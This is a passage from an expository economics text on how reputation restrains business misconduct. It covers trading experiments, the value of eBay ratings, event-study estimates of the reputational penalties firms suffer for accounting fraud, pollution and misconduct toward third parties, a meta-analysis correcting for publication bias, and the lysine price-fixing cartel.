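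The documents cannot easily settle this. They come from the storeroom of a single synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. Of the 818 published documents about known traders, only 26 are court records. Edwards and Ogilvie contend that such a haphazard collection cannot show how much the courts mattered. Even a complete archive would leave some doubt, because agents would give merchants little reason to sue whether they feared lawsuits or the loss of their reputations. The evidence for collective punishment is also thin, since the dispute over Greif's examples concerns only five cases.

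### Separating reputation from good character

Letters and interviews rarely show whether a trader deals honestly because he wants the next order or because he would be ashamed to cheat. An experimenter can separate these motives by changing what the trader stands to gain from honesty and seeing whether he behaves differently. If he stops being honest when there is no repeat business to win, his honesty was strategic.

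Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, compared laboratory markets where a third party enforced contracts with markets where nobody did. Without enforcement, traders made most of their offers privately to particular partners and shared the gains equally. If a partner delivered low effort or bad quality, they ended the relationship. The relationships that lasted had generous terms and high quality from the start, and the market came to resemble what Brown and colleagues call "bilateral trading islands". With third-party enforcement, most offers were public, most deals were one-off, and traders did not care whom they dealt with.

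The generous terms gave each trader something to lose, as Klein and Leffler's price premium does. The comparison also suggests that people build lasting relationships partly as a substitute for enforcement. Macaulay's Wisconsin manufacturers had both enforceable contracts and long relationships, perhaps because suing cost money, took time and ruined the chance of further orders.

Character also mattered in the laboratory. The economists Roe and Wu used simple games to measure how much people cared about other players' gains, then compared the results with how the same people traded under contracts. Sellers who had shown concern for the total gain shirked less. A market can therefore contain some people who are honest from conviction and others who are honest only because it is profitable, and a buyer who is treated well may be unable to tell which kind of seller she is dealing with.

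List (2006), in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, studied sports-card dealing through a laboratory experiment and a field experiment in the market where his subjects normally traded. Collectors pay far more for a card in excellent condition, and an ordinary buyer may not be able to judge the condition, so a dealer can pass off a poor card as a better one. In the laboratory, the subjects gave up money to treat others well, as if they had social preferences. In the market, they behaved much as pure self-interest would predict.

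Dealers who expected to deal with a buyer again supplied better quality, but only when the buyer could have a third-party certifier check it. Dealers acting from conscience would have supplied better quality even without a certifier. List concludes that concern for reputation explains much of the market behaviour that looks like fairness.

The experiment also supports the view that reputation restrains cheating only when someone can detect it. List infers that reputation and the monitoring of quality strengthen each other, and that private certifiers can solve the problem without the state. His conclusion applies to goods that a certifier can grade, and certifiers could not grade apple juice in the early years of the Beech-Nut fraud.

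People who know that a researcher is studying them may behave better than they do at work, and the laboratory results alone would have made the dealers look kinder than they were. But List's findings concern only one trade, and they do not show that Macaulay's businessmen were insincere when they talked about keeping their word.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

On the auction site eBay, the same two people seldom trade twice, but buyers leave ratings that later buyers can read. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, point out that shared reputations like these can deter cheating, and discourage dishonest sellers from entering, in markets where people trade often but rarely with the same partner. Parents buying baby food are in a similar position, although they have no list of ratings to consult.

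Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured what such a record is worth. They had an established dealer in vintage postcards sell matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name and the other under a name new to buyers. Since the seller and the type of goods were the same, the difference in price came from the record. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under the established name, and the difference was 8.1 percent of the selling price.

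A dealer with sales of $100,000 a year would thus lose about $8,100 a year by starting again under a new name, until the new name had earned the same trust. Shapiro's newcomers bear the same kind of cost when they sell good juice at the price of bad. This loss gives the dealer a limited reason to protect his record. If he took $20,000 in payments and sent nothing, he would come out ahead even after a full year at the newcomer's lower prices, unless someone made him pay the money back.

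In the 2003 working paper of the same title, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues also compared new names that had one or two bad ratings with new names that had none. They found no effect on price, even though these sellers had few good ratings to offset the bad ones. Buyers may already have allowed for the risk of dealing with a newcomer, in which case they learned little from a first complaint. Either way, one or two complaints cost a new seller little, so he has less reason to avoid them.

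The same dealer filled the orders under every name in the postcard experiment, so it shows how buyers reward a good record but not how sellers respond to that reward. The sports-card dealers are better evidence of sellers' behavior, because they gave better quality when they expected repeat business and a certifier could check their cards.

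## How much more than the fine does a firm lose when misconduct is revealed?

The postcard dealer on eBay sold the same sort of cards under two names, so the difference in price showed the value of his good reputation. Economists can't make that comparison for a large company. Instead, they measure how far its share price falls when misconduct is revealed and estimate how much of the fall fines and lawsuits can explain.

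Fines and settlements usually explain little of the loss. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied American firms that regulators had charged with keeping false accounts. They attributed about 9 percent of shareholders' losses to legal penalties and two-thirds to lost reputation. Anyone can check the 9 percent, because fines and settlements are public, but the two-thirds is what remained of the loss after the researchers subtracted everything they could measure.

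### Reading a loss from a share price

A share is a claim on a firm's future profits. If investors learn that customers will leave or that lenders will charge more, the share price falls immediately, although the firm may take years to lose the money. The fall in price is well suited to measuring lost reputation, because Karpoff defines reputation as a present value.

Economists measure the loss with an event study, which estimates how far a share price moves on a piece of news after removing the movement of the market. Suppose a newspaper exposes misconduct at a firm worth $4 billion, and its shares fall by 12 percent on a day when the whole market falls by 2 percent. The simplest approach subtracts the market's change from the firm's. The abnormal return, the part that the market's movement does not explain, is −10 percent, a loss of $400 million.

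A more careful researcher first checks how strongly this share followed the market in the preceding months. If it usually moved 1.5 percent for every 1 percent in the market, it would have fallen 3 percent that day without the scandal, so the abnormal return is −9 percent and the loss is $360 million. Economists call this version the market model. It accounts for 83 percent of the sample in the working paper *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023).

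News of a scandal comes out in stages, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns from several days. Karpoff and colleagues counted only the days on which something about the case became public, because the American accounting cases took more than 50 months on average from the first rumour to the last settlement. Over that many trading days, random daily movements of 3 percent would accumulate to about 100 percent, and a real fall of 25 percent would be hard to distinguish from them.

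The result depends on the choice of days. If news of the misconduct leaked earlier, part of the fall in the share price has already happened. If the firm announces poor sales on the same morning, the measured fall includes the effect of both. Only 29 percent of the estimates in de Batz and Kočenda's collection come from studies that explicitly removed cases with other news at the same time.

### Subtracting the fine and the false gains

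The fall in the share price mixes several losses together. To isolate the reputational penalty, economists subtract the others:

reputational penalty = total loss − legal penalties − reversal of false gains.

A version of this method goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman's 1981 work on false advertising. The last term matters most where the misconduct consisted of deceiving investors, and Karpoff and colleagues believed they were the first to allow for it. They explain it with the example of a firm that owns assets with a book value of $100. Investors value firms of this kind at 1.5 times their assets, so the shares are worth $150. The managers then claim $10 of assets that do not exist, and the shares rise to $165. When the truth comes out, the price should drop by the $15 that the false claim added, even if nobody fines the firm or trusts it any less.

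Karpoff applied the formula to Xerox in a 2012 chapter on reputation and misconduct. The photocopier company's shareholders lost $5.0 billion as news of its inflated earnings emerged. Legal penalties came to $0.523 billion. For the false inflation of the share price Karpoff gives $1.039 billion, but the market values in the same chapter imply $1.139 billion, so one digit is probably a misprint. With the consistent figure, the sum is

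5.0 − 0.523 − 1.139 = 3.338.

Xerox therefore lost about $3.3 billion in reputation, more than six times its legal penalty. The misprint makes little difference here, but it shows how the estimate depends on the figure for false inflation. Each dollar added to that figure reduces the reputational penalty by a dollar and leaves the legal penalty unchanged. If the accounts had inflated the share price by twice as much as Karpoff thinks, the reputational penalty would be $2.2 billion, about four times the legal one.

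### The accounting frauds of 1978 to 2002

Xerox could be an unusual case. Karpoff and colleagues collected all 585 enforcement actions for false accounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, and the Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002. They followed the cases until November 2005. Every case includes a charge under a 1977 law that allowed the SEC to pursue firms for keeping false books without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

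The largest share price falls came before regulators had commented publicly. The table shows abnormal returns on the day of the news for the announcements with price data.

| News | Announcements | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public sign of trouble | 328 | −25.2% | −17.6% |
| Firm reports that it is under investigation | 230 | −14.4% | −9.7% |
| Investors file a class-action lawsuit | 167 | −8.9% | −5.3% |
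| SEC or Department of Justice takes formal action | 586 | −6.6% | −2.8% |

In most of the first group, the firm itself disclosed a problem with its accounts. Platinum Software's shares fell 64 percent in a day when it announced that four senior officers were leaving and that it would have to correct its results. Share prices fell after 98.5 percent of the 328 first announcements.

Adding up the daily percentage losses gives an average loss of 38 percent for the 384 firms that had enough data for the rest of the calculation. For a slightly larger group of 424 firms, the average is 51 percent, which implies that the extra 40 firms lost an average of about 174 percent each. The sum can exceed 100 percent because each fall starts from a lower price. For example, a share that falls by 60 percent three times has a summed loss of 180 percent. It is better to rely on the dollar losses, which avoid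 this problem because the three economists multiplied each day's percentage fall by the firm's value the day before.

In dollars, the 384 firms lost $152.5 billion. Karpoff and colleagues divided it as follows.

| Part of the loss | Billions of dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and other payments to regulators | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Class-action settlements | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Reversal of false gains | 37.4 | 24.5% |
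| Reputational penalty | 101.5 | 66.6% |

They found that for every $1 by which false accounts had raised its market value, a firm lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08. Of the $3.08, legal penalties accounted for $0.36 and lost reputation for $2.71. They also put the reputational penalty at over 7.5 times all the legal penalties together. That ratio reflects a small error in the article, which gives settlements as 5.53 percent of the total when its dollar amounts make them 5.63 percent. The corrected ratio is just under 7.5.

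Legal penalties were very uneven. Fines and settlements averaged $23.5 million across all 585 firms, but most firms paid nothing. Regulators fined only 47 of them, and half of those fines were below $900,000. In contrast, the telephone company WorldCom was fined $2.28 billion, and Cendant and AOL Time Warner settled with their shareholders for $2.83 billion and $2.41 billion. Those three payments make up more than half of all the legal penalties in the sample. The fine on WorldCom, which went bankrupt, was later reduced to $750 million. Using the lower figure for this one company would raise the headline ratio from about 7.5 to 8.5.

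Reputational losses are uneven too. The average firm lost $397 million in total, but the median firm lost $21 million. For 78 of the 384 firms, about one in five, the subtraction left zero or a negative number, and a negative number would mean that the scandal had improved the firm's reputation. Karpoff and colleagues set those cases to zero when they looked at which kinds of firm lose most. The ratio of 7.5 therefore compares totals across all the firms, and a particular firm's ratio could be much higher or lower.

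Klein and Leffler's theory implies that firms have more reputation to lose when buyers cannot check what they sell. Karpoff and colleagues tested this using spending on research and the share of a firm's assets that are intangible, such as patents and brands. Reputation made up a larger part of the loss for firms with high values of either, as the theory predicts. But the statistical support is modest. Both results narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold, and only the research spending result holds up when the loss is measured in dollars.

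### Recalls, sales and the cost of money

Product recalls offer another way to check the size of reputational losses. A carmaker that recalls a faulty model has not usually lied to its investors, so there is little share-price inflation to subtract, and the direct costs of repairs and refunds are easier to estimate than the effect of a false balance sheet. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) estimated that when a firm recalled a car or drug, its value fell by about twelve times the direct cost of the recall.

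Lost trust cannot explain all of the twelvefold figure, because the fall in share price also includes the expected cost of lawsuits over the recall. Car recalls are also weaker evidence than the figure suggests. In one later analysis, share prices rebounded about a week after the announcement, cancelling most of the fall. The remaining losses were mostly confined to 1977 and 1978, when regulators were enforcing the rules vigorously, and to Chrysler, which was vulnerable at the time. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) separately re-examined the 1985 evidence in the journal that had published it. If prices bounce back within days, investors may have overreacted, and a study that stops measuring after a day or two will record a penalty that did not last.

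If a share price falls because investors expect customers and lenders to offer worse terms, those terms should appear later, and there is some evidence that they do. Earlier research cited in *Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) found that a large recall can sharply reduce demand for the maker's products in the near term. Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs, cited by Karpoff and colleagues, studied misconduct other than false accounts and found that it was followed by lower earnings and a higher cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders demand for their money. The drop in Beech-Nut's sales after the indictment fits the same pattern.

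This later evidence makes it hard to attribute the whole remainder to an arithmetic error, but it is less conclusive for accounting fraud than for fake apple juice. After a fraud is exposed, earnings may fall because customers leave or because the business was always weaker than its accounts showed. Similarly, a bank may charge a firm more because it distrusts the firm or because the true accounts show heavy debts. Separating these explanations requires knowing who changed their behaviour and why. In *Hacking corporate reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) use data breaches, in which criminals steal a firm's records, and a wider set of damaging events to study which stakeholders react and what the firm does to repair its reputation.

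### What else is in the remainder

The reputational loss is estimated as a remainder, so it includes any error in the amounts subtracted. In the accounting cases, the most doubtful of these amounts is the reversal of false gains. Karpoff and colleagues estimated it by multiplying each firm's largest asset write-off in any one year of its case by the typical ratio of market value to assets in its industry. This assumes that the lie changed the amount of assets investors thought they were buying, but not what they would pay for each dollar of assets.

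False accounts often raise the multiple of earnings that investors will pay, as well as the reported earnings. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year but reports $11 million, and its false figures also make it look as if it is growing. Investors pay 20 times reported earnings, which values the firm at $220 million. The true figures show no growth, so investors would pay only 12 times earnings, or $120 million. When the truth comes out, the firm loses $100 million in value. If other firms in the industry sell for 15 times earnings, a researcher will count $1 million times 15, or $15 million, as false gains and the remaining $85 million as lost reputation, even if every customer and lender trusts the firm exactly as much as before.

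Karpoff and colleagues mention a version of this problem, in which a firm with false accounts also invests too much and its prospects look worse once the truth comes out. They reply that even if the industry ratios were 50 percent higher, the reputational penalty would still be more than five times the legal one. After subtracting legal penalties, $138.9 billion of the loss remains, so the false gains would have to be 3.7 times their estimate to leave no reputational loss. An error that large is easy to imagine for one fast-growing firm, as in the example above, but much harder for all 384 firms together.

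The same data give some reason to think the subtraction was too small, though. The remainder was a larger fraction of the loss at firms whose stock had risen more during the years of deception. Of the characteristics the three economists tested, this price rise had the strongest statistical support. They interpreted it as a sign of how serious the fraud was, but the same pattern would appear if some of the false inflation had not been subtracted and was counted as reputational loss. The link is weaker when the loss is measured in dollars, so it is only weak evidence by itself.

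The study also measured the false gains from corrected earnings instead of written-off assets, for 47 firms with complete records. The reputational share of the loss averaged 72 percent with earnings and 47 percent with assets. The share is large with either method, and the main results use assets, which give the smaller one. But the choice between two reasonable methods changes the average by 25 percentage points.

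The legal term could also be wrong. Investors do not know what the fine will be when the news breaks, so the method uses the fine the firm eventually received in place of the one they expected. If they feared a much larger fine, the difference is counted as lost reputation. In that case, share prices should rise when the case ends. They fell by another 4.9 percent on average when regulators announced the outcome, and 85 percent of these announcements brought a fall. This counts against exaggerated fear of fines as the explanation for the remainder, at least for firms whose shares were still trading by then.

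The legal term also omits lawyers' bills. Karpoff and colleagues allow for them by assuming that firms spent as much on their defence as they paid in fines and settlements, and the reputational penalty is still about 6.5 times the legal penalties. They deliberately count the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new internal controls as part of the reputational penalty. Their measure is therefore a little wider than the definition used here, since a company that hires more auditors loses money without anyone offering it worse terms.

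Other errors understate the reputational penalty. About half of the 384 firms failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, and the method cannot record losses after the shares stop trading. It also ignores information that leaked between official announcements, counts fines at face value although firms paid them years later, and makes no allowance for insurance or tax relief. Many of the firms that failed or left the exchange may have been doomed before the scandal revealed it. Karpoff and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the 194 survivors, which are less likely to have been insolvent all along, and found a larger reputational penalty of $3.83 for each dollar of false value. The survivors may still have been worse businesses than their accounts claimed, as the example of the growing firm illustrates.

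### The choice of cases

Karpoff and colleagues read the enforcement files themselves. Many researchers instead use ready-made lists of class-action lawsuits, corrected accounts, or the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, which announce cases involving accountants. These lists miss cases, since 19 percent of the 585 enforcement actions never received such a release and only 39 percent led to a class-action lawsuit. They also include cases that do not belong, because many of the releases have nothing to do with false accounts and many firms correct their figures after an honest mistake.

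The gaps can change the measured penalty. Investors have little reason to sue unless they have lost money, so a list of lawsuits tends to omit frauds that barely moved the share price, which makes the average fall look larger than it was. A list of official releases can make it look smaller. The table above shows an average fall of 25 percent at the first sign of trouble, and a researcher who starts from the regulator's announcement months later will miss most of it. De Batz and Kočenda cite 2017 work by Karpoff and co-authors as finding that measured market reactions differ with the source of the data.

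Even a complete list of enforcement actions includes only the cases regulators chose to pursue. The SEC may well have looked harder at firms whose shares had just collapsed, which would put too many collapses into the sample. Karpoff and colleagues worked backwards from the later files to find the first sign of trouble, and could do so in 371 of the 585 cases. Their figures are good evidence of what happened to firms the SEC pursued, but weaker evidence of what a typical dishonest firm should expect.

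### Correcting for unpublished results

De Batz and Kočenda (2024), in *Financial crime and punishment*, combined 480 estimates from 111 event studies of financial crimes by listed firms. The studies cover some 32,500 cases in 17 countries between 1965 and 2018, including insider trading, price manipulation and false accounts. On average, the studies reported that a firm's shares lost 4.8 percent over the days around the news.

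The two economists suspected that this average was too large because of publication bias. Researchers and journals expect share prices to fall after a scandal, so a study that finds a clear fall is easier to publish than one that finds no fall. A researcher can also try several sets of days around the event and report the one with the most striking result.

Without such a bias, small, imprecise studies should miss the true figure in both directions about equally often. If the ones that found a small fall or a rise went unpublished, the published imprecise studies will show larger falls than the precise ones. De Batz and Kočenda found that pattern, most strongly in the American studies. They also found that results bunched just past the thresholds for statistical significance.

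To measure the bias, they fitted a line through the estimates:

abnormal return = β₀ + β₁ × standard error + noise.

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. If β₁ is negative, less precise studies report bigger falls. β₀ is the fall expected from a study with no imprecision, so it serves as the corrected estimate. They repeated this with about ten variations, including some that do not assume a straight line.

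Averaged over all these methods, the corrected loss was 1.3 percent over the window of days that each study used, compared with a published average of 4.8 percent. A second calculation, which first converted every result to a loss per day, reduced the average from 1.8 to 0.5 percent a day, or 2.1 percent over the average window of four days. When de Batz and Kočenda say that the literature exaggerates the loss by more than three times, they are comparing 4.8 with 1.3, or 1.8 with 0.5. Comparing 4.8 with 2.1 gives a factor of about 2.3, but it mixes the two scales. The size of the correction is uncertain, because the straight-line methods alone gave an average loss of 1.7 percent over the window and the others gave 0.4 percent.

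Part of the pattern could arise without publication bias. Accounting frauds bring large falls that vary a lot between firms, which makes the average imprecise. Studies of accounting fraud would then have both larger falls and larger standard errors than studies of lesser offences, even if researchers had published every result. De Batz and Kočenda tried to address this by predicting each standard error from the number of crimes in the study, and the estimated bias was then particularly large. That helps, but studies of more serious crimes may also include fewer of them, since major frauds are rare.

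### What the correction does to the ratio

The correction applies to the whole fall in the share price, including the part that reflects fines and false gains. De Batz and Kočenda do not estimate a corrected ratio of reputational to legal penalties, and they would have little data for one, since only 9 percent of their sample has an estimate of the reputational penalty.

Still, the reputational penalty is what remains after the other losses are subtracted, so a lower estimate of the total loss would shrink it sharply. If a firm loses the published average of 4.8 percent of its value, and the loss splits in the proportions that Karpoff and colleagues found, legal penalties account for 0.43 percent and the reversal of false gains for 1.18 percent. The remaining 3.19 percent is the reputational penalty, about 7.5 times the legal part. If the true total were 2.1 percent and the other two losses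 stayed the same, the reputational penalty would be 0.49 percent, barely more than the legal one. If the total were 1.3 percent, there would be no reputational penalty left.

That calculation would not fairly correct Karpoff and colleagues' figures. Publication bias affects which studies reach print, and is no reason to shrink the measured losses of 384 firms, nearly all of whose shares fell sharply on the first bad news. The calculation also assumes that the legal and false-gains terms stay the same when the total shrinks. If the missing studies mostly covered minor offences with minor fines, all the terms would shrink together and the ratio might hardly change. The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason to expect a typical exposed firm to lose a few percent of its value, much less than the accounting frauds suggest. It barely changes the ratio for accounting fraud and provides no reliable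 ratio for other misconduct.

The ratio also depends on how heavily a country fines its firms. Average fines in the studies that reported them were about $50 million in the United States and €0.9 million in France. An event study of French cases, listed in Collien, Friedrich and Quick's *Characteristics of Firm Misconduct and Effects on Capital Market Reactions* (2023), found an average fall of 0.8 percent in market value. For a firm worth €5 billion, that mild fall would be €40 million, more than 40 times the average fine. A high multiple can therefore mean either that investors punish misconduct severely or that regulators impose small fines. The same ambiguity applies to *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, by Armour, Mayer and Polo, which found reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine in Britain.

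Collien and colleagues also tested whether the older, mostly American results hold elsewhere. They collected press reports on 96 cases of illegal conduct by listed German firms between 2010 and 2019 and measured the abnormal return from the day before the news to the day after. The average was −3.2 percent, or −1.9 percent without the accounting frauds. The second figure is close to the 2.1 percent loss that de Batz and Kočenda estimated with an entirely different method, although their estimate corrects an average that included accounting frauds.

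When the three researchers compared types of misconduct, the only clear differences were between accounting fraud and the other types. Estimates for accounting fraud itself vary widely in the earlier studies they list, from an average fall in share price of 0.5 percent, in 433 Chinese cases dated by the regulator's announcement, to the 25 percent that Karpoff and colleagues measured at the first sign of trouble.

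## Whose injuries does the market punish?

Accounting fraud costs firms so much partly because it hurts people they need. Investors who have relied on false accounts can refuse to buy the firm's shares again, or pay less for them. Other victims do no business with the firm, so they have none to withdraw. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a municipal storm sewer and harms the fishermen downstream. The fishermen cannot take their business elsewhere because they never bought any plating. The company's customers want well-plated metal, and the dumping does not make the plating worse.

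The plating company would therefore not stop even if it were certain to be caught, because its customers are free to leave but have no reason to. It resembles the firm in the detection example that keeps all its income after its customers catch it.

Customers would have a reason to punish a company for dumping chemicals if the dumping showed something about how the company might treat them. In 1980 a grand jury indicted the chemical company FMC for giving the Environmental Protection Agency false figures on the carbon tetrachloride it had released into a West Virginia river. A buyer might wonder whether the firm also falsified its product tests. Alexander and Arlen argue in *Does Conviction Matter?* that a criminal settlement damages a firm's reputation only when it makes the people who deal with the firm think they run a greater risk themselves. They also argue that a formal conviction does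 no further damage to the firm's reputation if a settlement without one would have revealed the same facts.

### One announcement per case

Between 2001 and 2011, Britain was a better place to test this than the United States. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator, normally announced a case only after it had established misconduct and set the fine and any compensation, and investors almost never brought private lawsuits. Investors therefore learned of the offence and its legal cost on the same day, so researchers do not have to add up price falls over several years or guess what fine the market expected.

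Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements, 83 of which concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases that were already public, had an unknown amount of compensation, or coincided with a takeover or other company news. That left 40, including three from the London Stock Exchange, which policed its own junior market.

In 26 of these cases the firm had harmed customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage products or by telling the market important news late. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, mostly by failing to report share transactions or to follow anti-money-laundering rules. Bank of Scotland appears in both groups. In 2003 the FSA fined it £750,000 for handling savings schemes so badly that 30,000 customers risked losing money, and a year later fined it £1.25 million for breaking the money-laundering rules.

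The table shows the average results as a percentage of each firm's market value, over the three days around the announcement.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | none (a gain of 0.43%) |

The firms that harmed third parties paid larger fines than those that harmed customers or investors, yet their share prices rose slightly, by an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference in share price reaction between the two groups is statistically significant. The shares of firms that had harmed customers or investors did not recover over the next ten days.

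The well-known figure from this study, a reputational loss of nearly nine times the fine, averages all 40 cases and leaves out compensation. But compensation is also a legal penalty, and it sometimes far exceeds the fine. In 2002 Abbey Life, a subsidiary of Lloyds, had to pay a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation for mis-selling mortgage products. Including compensation lowers the average ratio to about five. For the 26 cases with injured customers or investors, it is about 7.5, the same as for the American accounting frauds.

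There are only fourteen third-party cases, and half of them were failures to report transactions. Investors may have ignored these because the offence was dull and did little damage, not because the victims did not deal with the firm. The size of the fine, which the FSA was supposed to match to the seriousness of the breach, did not predict the reputational loss, which counts somewhat against that explanation. When the researchers restore the cases they had excluded, bringing the sample to 80, the loss for firms that harmed customers or investors shrinks to 1.32 percent and is no longer statistically significant on one of the two tests. The figure for third-party cases stays close to zero in every version.

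Armour and colleagues also considered whether share prices fell only because the firms had lost the profits from a banned activity, as Beech-Nut lost its savings on apples. If so, shares should fall further after offences that had clearly made money, such as mis-selling, than after those that had not, such as slow handling of customers' orders. They found no such difference.

### Fraud and bribery

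Karpoff and the economist John Lott had already compared frauds with different victims in 1993. They examined 132 cases of alleged or proven corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. According to a University of Washington press release, the firms lost an average of $60.8 million in market value, of which legal costs accounted for 5.5 percent, or about $3.3 million. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs.

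That probably overstates the reputational loss in the cases of false accounts, because the remainder still includes the reversal of false gains. Even if that reversal made up a quarter of the loss, as in the later accounting study, the reputational loss would still be much larger than the legal costs.

Armour and colleagues cite the 1993 paper and the 2009 work on earnings by Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs as finding only small and statistically insignificant losses when the victims had no dealings with the firm. The same difference appears outside the stock market. Employee turnover is reported more often after corporate crimes that harm customers, such as fraud, than after those that harm third parties, such as pollution.

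A company that bribes a foreign official to win a contract harms rival bidders and the taxpayers who overpay, but its shareholders may gain and its customers at home lose nothing. Karpoff, Lee and Martin, who wrote the accounting study, later examined American prosecutions for foreign bribery and found little reputational loss unless the case also involved financial fraud. Investors may not care much that a company cheated a foreign ministry, but they do care if it lied to them.

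### What polluters lose

Pollution is a better test than clerical failures at British banks because the harm is clearly not trivial. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental laws lost a significant part of their market value, but the loss was about as large as their legal penalties. They concluded that the law is the main restraint on polluters.

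*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager that specialises in sustainable investment. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the first report was of an allegation and 1.58 percent when it was of a formal charge. In the cases with penalty data, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and compliance or cleanup costs averaged $93.6 million.

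These legal penalties were 2.26 percent of the firms' market value, while their share prices fell by an average of 0.62 percent. Subtracting the penalties from the loss in value, the usual method, would therefore give a negative reputational penalty. This is partly because the newspaper first reported some cases when they were settled, and by then investors may already have allowed for the cost. Without those cases, about 20.5 percent of the loss can be attributed to reputation, and that share is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

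Firms that later paid larger fines or damages had lost more market value when the news first broke, but the type of environmental harm made no difference. If investors had feared that disgusted customers would leave, the more alarming kinds of pollution would probably have caused larger losses. The cost of cleaning up made no difference either, which is odd if investors were adding up legal costs, because it averaged about seven times the fine. Investors may have already known about the contamination and learned only about the prosecution.

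Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the study in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. For the original period, they confirmed that share prices fell but found no significant reputational penalty. In more recent cases, share prices fell less, and there was again no significant reputational penalty on average. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent, but the newer cases address the most obvious objection to the first study, that its data end before social media and the growth of ethical investment. Even with an average close to zero, a few firms could have lost a great deal.

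### Do customers boycott polluters?

One reply is that people do care about fishermen they have never met. Karpoff and colleagues accepted in 1999 that customers, employees and suppliers concerned about the environment might change the terms on which they deal with a polluter. A town might also refuse an incinerator from a waste firm that has broken the rules elsewhere.

The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico gave drivers about as strong a reason to shun an oil company as they are likely to get. An explosion on a rig drilling for BP killed 11 workers, oil flowed into the sea for almost three months, and campaigners called for a boycott. BP sold petrol under its own name, often across the road from a competitor. The economists Lint Barrage, Eric Chyn and Justine Hastings estimated that in the month after the spill, sales at BP stations fell by 4.2 percent and their margins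 by 2.9 cents a gallon.

A station that usually sold 100,000 gallons a month would therefore lose 4,200 gallons of sales and about $2,800 of margin on the rest. BP stations kept about 96 percent of their sales, even though switching brands cost most drivers almost nothing. Much of the loss also fell on independent owners, who ran most of the stations, rather than on BP. BP could sell the petrol its stations did not need to other distributors, because refiners and wholesalers trade petrol as a commodity, regardless of brand.

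A driver who goes past the nearest BP station gets nothing better in return, unlike a mother who stops buying Beech-Nut. The driver has to care enough to go out of her way, and to keep doing so after the news coverage ends.

Barrage and her co-authors also found that BP lost less on price where it had advertised more heavily before the spill. Its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign had presented it as environmentally responsible, so a green image may have protected the company from the consequences of not living up to it. Astvansh and Ramani (2026), in *The Cost of Broken Promises*, found the reverse. In their data, firms with a larger environmental footprint have weaker brands among customers, and both advertising and a reputation for social responsibility strengthen the association. They suggest that customers see a large footprint as a broken promise.

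Both results can be true, since one concerns purchases after a single disaster and the other concerns customers' opinions of brands. But the brand study shows only an association, and customers who think less of a company may still buy from it. The petrol figures are better evidence of the sales a polluter loses. Flammer (2013) reports that share prices fall on news of environmentally harmful behaviour, but investors could be expecting fines as easily as boycotts.

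Firms seem to know whose opinion matters to the market. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues found in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility* that firms did more to repair their reputations after serious environmental or social misconduct was exposed. These efforts typically did not benefit the people harmed. Firms aimed them at consumers, whatever the offence. Share prices rose after gestures towards customers and shareholders but not after gestures towards anyone else.

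### Partners who keep faith at others' expense

Repeated dealing can harm outsiders as well as fail to protect them. The rival shops in the second section could sustain a secret agreement on high prices with the same threats that kept the two merchants honest, and real companies have done so. In the early 1990s the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) and its Asian rivals fixed the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed. Each producer could have made more money by secretly selling above its quota. To prevent this, they exchanged sales figures, and a company that had sold too much by the end of the year was supposed to buy lysine from one that had sold too little. On an FBI recording, ADM's president told executives of a Japanese producer that his company thought of its competitors as friends and its customers as the enemy.

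The lysine producers needed the same things as any honest trading community: a long future together, news of who had cheated, and partners they could identify. Their victims, unlike the fishermen, were customers, who could in principle have bought elsewhere. But the cartel included most of the sellers, so buyers had few alternatives, and because it was secret, they did not know they had a reason to leave.

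Communities that punish dishonest members can use the same methods against outsiders. The diamond dealers tried this on Martin Rapaport, whose price list helped buyers and sellers see what stones were worth. They failed because individual dealers had no reason of their own to avoid him, whereas members of a cartel lose money directly when one of them undercuts the rest. A community's ability to punish therefore doesn't show whether it will protect customers or exploit them.

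Leniency for members who report a cartel is the law's best tool against cartels, and it works by destroying this trust. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has promised not to criminally prosecute the first qualifying member to come forward. This increases the gain from betraying the other members, which raises the critical discount factor, and cartels whose members are not patient enough to meet it fall apart. Prosecutors broke the lysine cartel with the help of an informant inside ADM, which paid a $100 million fine in 1996 for fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid.

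### What the law has to supply

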